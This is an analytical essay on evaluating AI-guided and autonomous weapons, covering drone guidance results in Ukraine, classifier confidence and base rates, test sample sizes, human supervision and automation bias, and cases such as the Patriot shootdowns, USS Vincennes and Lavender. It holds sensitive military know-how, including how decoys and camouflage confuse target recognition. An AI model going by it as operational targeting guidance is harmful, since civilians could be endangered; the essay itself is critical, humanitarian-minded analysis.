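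Units that used the technology report varying results. In one unit's tests of the TFL-1 module, all of the first ten launches hit. In combat use by the Nemesis brigade, about half of 20 launches succeeded, according to a pilot, but 20 launches are too few to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 70%. A National Guard drone commander, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), called his own trials of AI guidance "quite inconclusive" and said that a skilled pilot with good equipment could reach 80% without it. According to Euromaidan Press, the head of AI at Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology accelerator, says that the share of drones hitting their targets keeps falling. Because the hit rate changes over time, a fair comparison would need drones with and without the module, flown in the same weeks against the same jamming.

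The evidence from 2026 shows that the technology has spread but doesn't supply that comparison. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) reports that AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026, and thinks it has largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated Jajcay. Units probably wouldn't have adopted it so widely if it didn't help. The Fourth Law and its partner TAF Industries claim two to four times better results, but 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* warns that these are manufacturers' estimates with no details of how anyone tested them.

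The HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing, hit its target in only five of 14 cases in Ukraine, according to a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *WELT*. Helsing says that it hit nearly every time in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and Helsing (2026) adds that the unit that tested it at the front asked for over 1,000 more. However, according to a German defence ministry presentation reported by Kyiv Post, the HX-2s meant for Ukraine lacked the components needed for their AI functions, including terminal guidance. The low hit rate is therefore probably not strong evidence against AI guidance, since the drones in the 14 attacks may have lacked it.

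### Following a target and choosing one

When The Fourth Law demonstrated its module to CSIS, the pilot spotted a moving lorry on the screen and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the lorry. One algorithm then tracked the lorry from frame to frame while another flew the drone, and a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) kept refining the lorry's outline.

None of this requires the software to distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one, so even a well-measured 80% hit rate would not be evidence that the drone can find its own targets. Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone works similarly, striking autonomously after operators have determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. A Ukrainian programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and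 Russia are getting closer* calls such functions "task-level autonomy".

The distinction is less clear when the drone loses sight of the target. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes software that can find the target again after an interruption. If the pilot locked on to one lorry in a mixed column and smoke then hid it, the software has to identify that lorry among those that emerge. A reviewer should ask whether the drone breaks off or selects the nearest match.

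Other drones choose their targets from the start. Ukraine's Hornets can identify and track targets by themselves after a crew launches them towards an area, according to experts cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). One expert, Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes, said the system had trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. That footage should help it find Russian military lorries. How often it mistakes a civilian lorry for one depends on how many civilian lorries it also trained on, and Brown's account does not include that number.

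A 2024 combat test in Ukraine doesn't show whether autonomous drones can recognise their targets. According to a New Scientist report relayed in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. Because the drones were allowed to attack everything, they didn't need to tell a soldier from a villager. The test was a one-off, and Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

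### How a picture becomes a label

A camera image reaches the software as a grid of numbers. A recognition system first detects patches that might be of interest, then classifies each one, then tracks it as it moves. Classification usually relies on a neural network trained on many labelled examples. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that such a system compares camera images with stored examples but doesn't understand the situation as an operator would.

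For each patch, the network produces a raw score for every class it knows. A common formula turns these into confidence scores that add up to 100%:

confidence in a class = e^(its raw score) / sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

Suppose a network can classify objects only as tanks, lorries or cars, and gives a patch raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for those classes. (The numbers here and in the examples below are invented.) The formula yields about 94% for "tank". If a patch showing a combine harvester, which isn't among the classes, happens to get the same raw scores, the software will also report a tank with 94% confidence. The 94% means only that "tank" fitted much better than "lorry" or "car".

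Designers can add a class for "none of these", or score each class separately, but the network still needs to learn from enough pictures of harvesters or similar objects. They can also calibrate the scores by checking how many of the pictures that scored about 90% the software got right, then adjusting the scale until the score matches that share. This works for pictures like the ones they checked. If half the vehicles in those pictures were military, the scores will be much too high on a road where hardly any are.

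### The same detector on two roads

A hypothetical detector correctly flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. It scans 1,000 vehicles on one road, where 10 are military, and 1,000 on another, where 500 are.

| | 10 military vehicles | 500 military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 9.5 | 475 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 19.8 | 10 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 32% | 98% |

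The detector performs equally well on both roads. On the first, it would flag about 20 civilian vehicles (2% of 990) and about 10 military ones (95% of 10), so a drone that attacked everything it flagged would strike about two civilian vehicles for every military one.

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the detector as 98% correct after testing it on an even mix of vehicles. The figure might hold near a front line that civilians have left. It would mislead a force that sent the same drone to search supply roads far to the rear, where the Hornets operate, over 100 miles away by Brown's account. The figure would not hold for the Altius above the village either, unless nearly everyone with a car had already left.

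A designer might respond by making the detector flag a vehicle only at a very high score. It might then catch 80% of military vehicles and wrongly flag just 0.1% of civilian ones. On the first road, it would flag eight military vehicles and about one civilian one, so 89% of its detections would be correct. That is an improvement, but the detector would miss two of the ten military vehicles. Someone would also have to show that the false alarm rate really is 0.1%, which takes far more testing than showing that it is 2%.

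The drone could also look twice and require the original detector to flag the vehicle both times. If the two looks were independent, this would leave 9.0 correct detections and 0.4 false ones, which is 96% correct. But two frames taken a moment apart by the same camera are far from independent, because whatever made a tractor look like a gun carriage in the first frame is still there in the second. A second look helps when it adds new information, such as a different angle or a heat image.

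Base rates are a problem for people too. The crews searching Kabul for one white Corolla were looking for a rare target among many similar cars, so they would also have needed a very low false alarm rate. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat the problem as specific to machines, but also shouldn't accept a claim that a detector is "98% accurate" unless it says where that figure applies, because base rates vary from place to place.

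### New ground, bad weather, decoys and damage

Even the 95% and 2% figures hold only while the pictures resemble those in the tests. A network learns whatever features distinguish the categories in its training pictures, and these can include the background. If most of the tanks stood in open fields and most of the lorries on roads, the network may have learned to identify a tank partly by the field around it.

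Conditions in Ukraine are often much worse than on a test range. The National Guard commander found that his system could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background, and that this was especially difficult in summer. Existing systems also had trouble tracking soldiers in woodland. Many FPV drones carry cheap, low-resolution cameras, and fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade ordinary and infrared images. CSIS gives a recognition range of up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, but an average of 1 kilometre in combat.

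The enemy also tries to make the software fail. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. Bondar says in one part of her report that AI counters decoys that fool the human eye, and in another that decoys confound recognition algorithms. Both can be true at different times, because a model retrained on last month's decoys may recognise them and still mistake next month's for real targets. A trick can also confuse the software without fooling people. In the city of Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse Russian image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

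A decoy mostly wastes the attacker's munitions, unless it stands near people. Changes to civilian vehicles may be more dangerous. If a delivery driver welds an anti-drone cage onto his van, a model trained on military vehicles with such cages may mistake the van for one of them.

Damage can cause software to miss a tank that has lost its turret but whose crew is still fighting, or to target a burnt-out one, which can keep its outline for months. Most of Jajcay's sorties were second strikes on targets that another weapon had already hit, and his commanders chose to use drones that way. Software that searches for tank shapes could also strike such targets again without anyone having decided to, perhaps while the surviving crew lie wounded beside the wreck.

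### What appearance doesn't reveal

International humanitarian law forbids attacks on people who are surrendering, or who are too badly injured to fight, as long as they commit no hostile act. A soldier can gain this protection in seconds without changing his uniform or his outline. Raised hands or a white cloth may signal surrender, but the camera has to pick them up. An engineer in the Nemesis brigade told Le Monde that the drones needed better cameras to recognise people with confidence. Recognising a gesture is harder still, and a wounded man lying still may look exactly like one taking cover.

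The problem grows as drones replace infantry. One Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. A soldier in that position can signal only to a camera. If the camera belongs to a drone that chooses its own targets, his life depends on whether the software can recognise his surrender, whatever the light or angle.

Civilian status is often invisible too, because it depends on what people do and how they use things. The ZIR, a recognition kit that CSIS describes, can classify infantry, tanks, lorries, minivans and "civilian automobiles". Its reported precision of about 90 centimetres measures only how accurately it aims. The kit would put a military minivan full of ammunition in the same class as a baker's minivan, and soldiers in ordinary cars in the "civilian" class. Yet the National Guard commander thought that AI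 guidance would be particularly useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. Those may be easy for a drone to follow once a pilot has checked them, but they are among the worst targets for software to choose by itself.

The shortcut can be worse when the targets are people. The State of Palestine warned in a 2023 submission to the CCW's expert group, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, that a system might associate all men of military age with being combatants. A model could learn this by accident if nearly all the men in its training footage were soldiers. Testing it on more footage from the same trenches would not reveal the mistake.

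A strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows that software can recognise an object correctly and still choose the wrong target. Russian operators launched a small Molniya drone towards a petrol station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the final aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering. Kramer reported for The New York Times that it killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Bondar told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a fully autonomous Russian drone killing civilians.

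The reports contain no sign that the software mistook anything for a propane tank. The immediate cause was the flight path, and people had chosen the station. But if the drone had cleared the building and found a tank, its recognition test would have counted that as a success. A propane tank at an ordinary petrol station is a civilian object unless the enemy's military use of it makes it a lawful target, and its shape doesn't show whether that is the case.

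A defender of autonomy can fairly reply that a pilot with the same grainy picture might also miss the white cloth or misjudge the van, so recognition trials should give people and software the same footage and count the errors each makes. The trials should also give the people the other information they would normally have, such as a radio report that a unit wants to surrender, because the software may have no way to receive it.

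### How many trials are enough

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, relying on a map that people had drawn. If the true chance of success is s, the chance of n successes in a row is sⁿ, so a system that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a single trial. At the usual 95% confidence, the demonstration therefore shows only that the success rate is above 5%. The TFL-1's ten hits out of ten show only that its rate is above about 74%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

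To show that errors are rare, a tester needs a much longer run. Suppose the claim is that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. A detector with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting through n civilian vehicles without an error. The tester wants this chance to be no more than 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher takes about 3,000 trials without an error. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free trials needed is 3 divided by the error rate to be ruled out, so ruling out 1 in 100 takes 300. If the detector makes one error, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to rule out the same 1 in 1,000 rate.

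The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand frames of one parked lorry are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Filming thirty lorries a hundred times each is better, but still provides far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

The trials also have to represent the conditions of use, because a good overall result can hide poor performance in one of them. If only 100 of the 3,000 vehicles appeared in snow, a run without errors rules out an error rate above about 3% in snow, compared with 0.1% overall. A force that wants the 0.1% limit for winter, night and towns needs about 3,000 trials in each. Simulation is a cheap way to run many trials and is good at finding faults, but an error-free simulation proves little until someone has shown that the software makes the same errors in simulated snow as in real snow.

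Even a representative test sample stops being representative once an enemy starts looking for the software's mistakes. If a certain pattern of netting fools the detector but appeared on only 1 vehicle in 5,000 during the trials, the enemy could put it on every vehicle the following week. Testers can prepare by paying a separate team to try to fool the system, but they can't estimate an error rate for the weaknesses that team misses.

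The number of false alarms also depends on how many vehicles the drones encounter. If a force's drones pass 50,000 civilian vehicles in a month, an error rate just below 1 in 1,000 still allows almost 50 false alarms. The test report can't show whether that is tolerable, because that depends on what happens after each false alarm.

These results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Retraining changes the whole network, so a version that has learned to ignore inflatable tanks may have become worse at recognising tractors. Repeating the old trials will catch some of these losses. But if developers have used the same pictures to tune the new version, an error-free result doesn't show that it can recognise targets in new ones. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers retrain their models frequently because decoys and camouflage keep changing. If a force updated its model every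 month and wanted to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 each time, it would need about 36,000 new, error-free trials a year.

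## Check what the human supervisor can do

Even a well-tested detector raises some false alarms, and a person may be able to catch them before the weapon strikes. Officials often reassure people that a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects that these phrases set no minimum for what the person must do, and that the label depends on where the loop is drawn. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop of keeping its distance from the car in front. Similarly, an officer who approves a list of targets in the morning is in the loop of the day's operation, but may have no part in the afternoon's strikes.

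### Five conditions

A supervisor changes the outcome of an attack only if she can notice a mistake and then do something about it. For that she needs:

1. enough time to look at the target and think;
2. information that doesn't come from the machine she is checking;
3. training in the task and in the ways this machine tends to fail;
4. authority to refuse, even when her commander wants more strikes;
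5. a working means of stopping the attack.

A supervisor needs time, information and authority, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. The crew in Kabul had eight hours and could have called off the strike at any point, but they had no good evidence of what the driver was doing. The people who reviewed the Minab target had the authority to remove it, but the database they relied on contained the mistake.

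The conditions apply differently to a person who must approve each attack and a person who can only stop one.

| | In the loop: must approve each attack | On the loop: can stop an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Until she decides, though others may hurry her | Until the weapon can no longer abort |
| Independent information | Another sensor, source or analyst for each target | The same, and she must also notice which attack needs checking |
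| Training | Recognising a bad recommendation | The same, and staying alert when little happens |
| Authority | To withhold approval | To halt an attack already under way |
| Means of stopping | Withholding approval; after launch, a link | A link that works and a weapon that responds in time |
| If she is distracted or cut off | The attack doesn't start | The attack goes ahead |

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If she is in the loop, the force loses an opportunity, but if she is on the loop, the machine's decision stands, whether she agreed with it or was looking at another screen.

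### How long a person on the loop has

Suppose the Altius above the village chooses a vehicle by itself from a kilometre away and dives at 100 km/h, with an operator who can call it off. (The numbers are invented, but the jamming and the delay resemble those reported from Ukraine.) Jamming cuts the link for the last 300 metres, and the picture reaches the operator three seconds late. The drone covers the 700 metres before the jamming in about 25 seconds, which leaves her about 22 seconds to see the vehicle, judge it and send the order. If the drone chooses its target at 400 metres, she is still "on the loop" but has only about half a second.

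She also has the full 22 seconds only if she is watching just this drone. If she supervises five that attack at once, she has little more than four seconds for each.

People are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs them to step in. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) collects cases from cars, airliners and air defence. In 2016, in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Professional pilots also have trouble, as on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot switched itself off. Faced with a flurry of warnings, the crew stalled the aircraft without realising it.

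Similarly, in a laboratory experiment on supervising an automated process, people performed better with an automated aid and found the work easier, but those with the most highly automated aid had trouble when they had to take over by hand. At every level of automation, people showed signs of complacency and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### What a review removes

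How much difference a reviewer makes depends on two rates: how many of the machine's errors she catches, and how many sound targets she rejects by mistake. Let e be the share of the machine's nominations that are wrong, c the share of those errors that she catches, and r the share of sound targets that she wrongly rejects. Then:

share of errors among approved attacks = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

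Suppose a machine nominates 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong targets and rejects 5% of the valid ones. She approves 5 wrong targets and 85.5 valid ones, so 5.5% of the approved targets are wrong. If automation bias cuts her catch rate to 10%, 9.5% of the approved targets are wrong. The table adds two variations, also with invented numbers.

| Review of 100 nominations | Wrong targets attacked | Sound targets attacked | Errors among attacks |
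|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Reviewer catches half the errors | 5 | 85.5 | 5.5% |
| The same, with automation bias | 9 | 85.5 | 9.5% |
| Two independent reviewers, each catching half | 2.5 | 81.2 | 3.0% |
| One reviewer on the loop, able to act in 40% of attacks | 8 | 88.2 | 8.3% |

The second and third rows would look the same on an organisation chart, with one trained person approving every attack. But the biased reviewer removes only one error in ten. If c and r were equal, she would be rejecting targets at random, and the share of errors would stay at 10% however many she rejected.

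A second reviewer, like a detector's second look, adds little unless she is independent of the first. If she looks at the same screen and knows that a colleague has approved the target, the share of errors may stay close to 5.5%. The legal scholar Mitt Regan says in a talk summarised in *Autonomous Weapons* that having a person involved at the last step doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight of the whole process. That person may see a confident label without knowing that earlier steps based it on a doubtful report.

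Review, like precision, can encourage a force to attack more often. If the better reviewer checks 200 nominations, 10 wrong attacks still go ahead, as many as from 100 nominations with no review. Her catch rate will probably also fall if she has to check twice as many nominations in the same working day.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The operator's role in the US Army's Patriot air defence system depends on its mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, and the operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires by itself at anything that meets set criteria, but the operator can halt the engagement.

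During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and had received no valid reply to the coded query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

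The causes went back further than those few minutes. The Patriot had come out of the 1991 Gulf War with a reputation for success, although analysts later disputed how many missiles it had stopped. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures and criticised the system's displays, its software and the way the Army operated it.

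According to Kahn and colleagues, in at least some of the incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. The operators had the authority to refuse and a working way to do so, but they lacked time, training in doubting the system, and a source of information that could have contradicted it. In practice the machine determined the outcome, and changing the mode would not by itself have changed that.

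### USS Vincennes, 1988

Fifteen years earlier, an American warship had shot down an airliner even though its automated system, Aegis, was right. Aegis resembles the Patriot, but the US Navy gave people a larger part in it. Several trained sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and climbed towards Dubai. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft ascending, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack. The ship fired and killed all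 290 people on board.

The crew already had the information that would have saved the airliner, so more might not have helped. They expected an attack and misread or ignored what did not fit. Having several people in the loop did not correct this, probably because they shared the same wrong report under the same stress.

A supervisor who could only veto the system's targets would not have shot down the airliner, because Aegis had not selected it as one. The crew could also attack when the system's reading contradicted their own, and a rule requiring both to agree would have stopped them. But that rule could be fatal to a ship if either the crew or the system failed to recognise a real attacker.

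Training can also settle in advance what happens when time runs out. In a 1991 manual, the Navy told crews that their friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty, and that they should send aircraft to look at a contact that did not respond. If time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. That is an understandable rule for a ship that one missile could sink. But it means that a default determines the decision under pressure, so anyone assessing a system should find out what its default is.

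### Lavender

The most disputed case involves a system that proposes people as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call that Israel's army had used an AI-based system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for killing. His account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, all of whom had first-hand involvement, according to the text reposted by Progressive Hub.

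An extract published by Longreads (2024) alleges that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why Lavender had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male. They allegedly did so even though the army knew that Lavender made what the army considered errors in about 10% of cases. According to The Conversation, another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when marked people returned home, often to their families.

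The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called some of the claims "baseless in fact". It said that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack, and denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions and to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

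Outsiders can't settle the dispute from this evidence. In an earlier statement, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the military acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", but people can use such tools and still check the targets carefully. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, responsibility would shift from the hurried officer to the people who set the threshold, but the targets would be no more reliable.

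If the 20-second check happened as described, it was too narrow as well as too short. Checking that a target is male can catch the mistake of marking a woman, but even an hour of it wouldn't reveal that a man is a civilian. The share of errors among approved attacks would therefore have stayed close to the machine's own 10%.

Thorough checking would have taken a lot of work. Reports put the number of people on Lavender's list at up to 37,000, a figure that is also disputed. At 20 seconds each, one person could check them all in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes each, it would take more than 12,000 hours, or about six working years. A force that wants both the machine's pace and a thorough review needs to show that it has enough reviewers to do both.

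The Israeli military's account would be easier to assess if it published how many nominations its analysts rejected. If a machine is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers reject only 1% of its nominations, the reviewers must be missing at least nine errors in ten. A very low rejection rate would therefore show that the review was failing, though a higher one would not prove that reviewers were rejecting the right nominations. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues that a clear procedure is needed despite the dispute over the numbers, because either Israel's safeguards were inadequate or outsiders cannot confirm that they were adequate.

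### What experiments show about automation bias

Incidents show how supervision failed, but not how often it fails. Researchers have measured failure rates in experiments, although so far mostly for simple tasks with nobody's life at stake.

Time pressure seems to make people use automation more. In a simulated exercise, people planning Tomahawk missile strikes used the automation significantly more often when they had less time. Their overall approach to the problem did not change significantly, so the result isn't evidence that they had stopped thinking for themselves.

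*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) points out that earlier research, including Cummings's 2004 work on time-critical decision aids, often had a limited sample or scope. Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds, then ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

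In most test rounds, participants then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The experimenters also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator trust AI more without making her better at spotting errors.

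However, switching isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to the machine's. Those with a perfect practice score switched about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

For their 2026 study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences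 such as practice scores.

This is encouraging evidence that military education may help, but it can't show which part of the education helped. The cadets were volunteers, and they weren't under fire during the test. They also did much better than the civilians in the practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52%) and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

Cadets in the experiment changed their minds in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so this difference is less reassuring than Kahn and colleagues suggest. They treat it as good calibration because people should trust tested systems more. But in a real unit, a manufacturer's claim of high precision might also make supervisors more willing to change their minds, and a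 misleading claim would then weaken their check on the machine's errors.

The advice in these experiments was also wrong about half the time, so participants had good reason to be careful. A supervisor whose machine errs in 2% of cases gets much less practice at finding errors. In a 2016 review cited in the West Point study, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to add a human check to an already accurate weapon, because people may get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer.

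Some remedies look promising. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review found that designs work best when they make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The Cove's article describes an imagined case in which a commander has 90 seconds to approve an AI recommendation and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. It proposes that the lawyer first ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows the target is lawful, and that a second person approve any strike above a set level of risk. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure, and 30 seconds is very little time for it, but the lawyer at least can't rely on the AI to answer the first question.

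### Brimstone: adding a person to a precise missile

Britain added human guidance to its Brimstone missile, which could already find targets by itself. The account below is the usual one, and anyone relying on it should check the details against Ministry of Defence records.

The Royal Air Force bought Brimstone to destroy columns of tanks. The missile's radar could search for armoured vehicles after launch, so the crew didn't have to keep aiming. This suited a battlefield with many tanks and few civilians. In Afghanistan, insurgents used the same pick-ups and motorcycles as civilians, and British rules required a person to control the choice of target, so Britain added a laser seeker around 2008. A person holds a laser spot on the chosen target, and the missile steers towards the reflected light. British aircraft later used this version in Libya.

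The change met most of the five conditions. The person with the laser could watch the target through a camera, which gave her information independent of the missile's radar. She could wait before firing. If a civilian appeared during the missile's flight, she could move the laser spot away, though she still had only a few seconds to do so.

It also required someone to stay within sight of the target, which gave up part of the advantage of a missile that needs no further help after launch. Britain accepted this because the missile could hit a vehicle accurately but couldn't identify whose it was. The case doesn't show how much civilian harm the laser prevented, since there is no comparable record of the radar-only missile in the same places. But it is evidence that closer human control can serve a military's own purposes even when its weapon is precise, since the control let Britain use the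 missile where it otherwise could not.

### When a veto makes decisions worse

Defenders of autonomy reply that people also make mistakes, and that a human veto can make an accurate machine less accurate. This is sometimes true, and the review calculation shows when it is.

A decision counts as right if the force attacks a sound target or rejects a wrong one. Without review, the machine in the example gets 90 out of 100 right. The reviewer who catches half its errors raises this to 90.5, because she stops 5 wrong attacks but also 4.5 sound ones. The reviewer with automation bias stops 1 wrong attack and 4.5 sound ones, which lowers the total to 86.5. In general, a veto lowers the number of right decisions when the reviewer rejects more sound targets than wrong ones, which happens when (1 − e) × r is larger than e × c.

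The more accurate the machine is, the more easily a human reviewer can lower the system's overall accuracy. If only 2 of the machine's 100 nominations are wrong, even the good reviewer stops 1 wrong attack and 4.9 sound ones. The number of right decisions falls from 98 to about 94, but the share of errors among the attacks that go ahead also falls, from 2% to about 1.1%. A manufacturer could truthfully cite the first change to say that the reviewer made the system less accurate, while a humanitarian organisation could cite the second to say, just as truthfully, that she nearly halved the error rate.

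Which measure matters depends on how much harm each mistake does. In this example, the veto is worth having if preventing one wrong attack is worth giving up five sound ones. That may be an easy choice when the targets are parked vehicles that the force can attack tomorrow and the wrong attack would kill a family. It is much harder when the targets are missiles heading for a ship with 300 people on board. If the reviewer wrongly rejects one of those targets, the missile may kill the crew, and a reviewer who needs ten seconds may be too slow to help. The two mistakes aren't equal under the law either, since attackers must presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

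The West Point study's figure for rejected AI advice is poor evidence of how often a veto would block a sound target. Both cadets and civilians reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which may seem to support the defenders' reply, but that figure probably includes many people who had nothing to correct. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet 236 cadets, with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials before any were excluded, and the analysis uses 516. It therefore seems to count cadets who were right from the start, and whom the AI agreed with, as having rejected its advice.

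Before removing the reviewer because she makes results worse, a force should measure how often she catches false targets and how often she rejects valid ones, under the workload and time pressure she will face. It can measure her catch rate by mixing known false targets into the nominations during exercises, without telling her which they are. With 100 false targets, a measured catch rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. If the rate is low, the force can first try giving her fewer targets, more time or a second source of information. Removing her makes sense only if those changes fail or are impractical, and if the machine's error rate is low enough for the place where it will operate.

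## Set limits before launch when nobody approves each attack

When nobody approves each attack, people still choose the weapon, when and where to launch it, and what the software may strike. Many states and campaigners want meaningful human control over every use of force. Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that the choices made before launch can amount to such control, even if nobody can contact the weapon afterward.

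### Wood's thermostat

Wood compares such a weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets the temperature and walks away still controls the heating, because the thermostat carries out her intention. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon applies rules, and the "policy loop", in which people write them. Wood thinks meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

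People can set these limits by choosing hardware that makes some attacks impossible. For example, a drone with a range of five miles can't strike a city fifty miles away. People can also restrict where and when the weapon operates. Finally, they can program what it accepts as a target, for instance by requiring several sensors to agree or by listing markings it must never attack.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. The people launching it therefore have to keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when they expect no farmers to be out. (During harvest many farmers work through the night, so even this simple limit takes local knowledge.)

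Wood says the user must understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and he doubts that anyone should use a weapon that keeps learning after launch. If these conditions are met, he thinks careful limits set before launch can leave a person more in control than a hurried approval would. An officer who accepts whatever a targeting system recommends is no longer using her own judgement, while a commander planning an unsupervised attack has to think it through because she can't correct it later.

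But Wood's idea of control is easy to satisfy. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, though negligently. By the same reasoning, a soldier who launches the anti-tank weapon knowing that it might hit a bulldozer still controls the weapon. Control in this sense helps a reviewer decide whom to hold responsible. To decide whether the risk to the bulldozer's driver is acceptable, she has to estimate how many such mistakes the limits allow.

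### How many wrongful attacks to expect

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

expected wrongful attacks = protected objects met × chance that each is attacked

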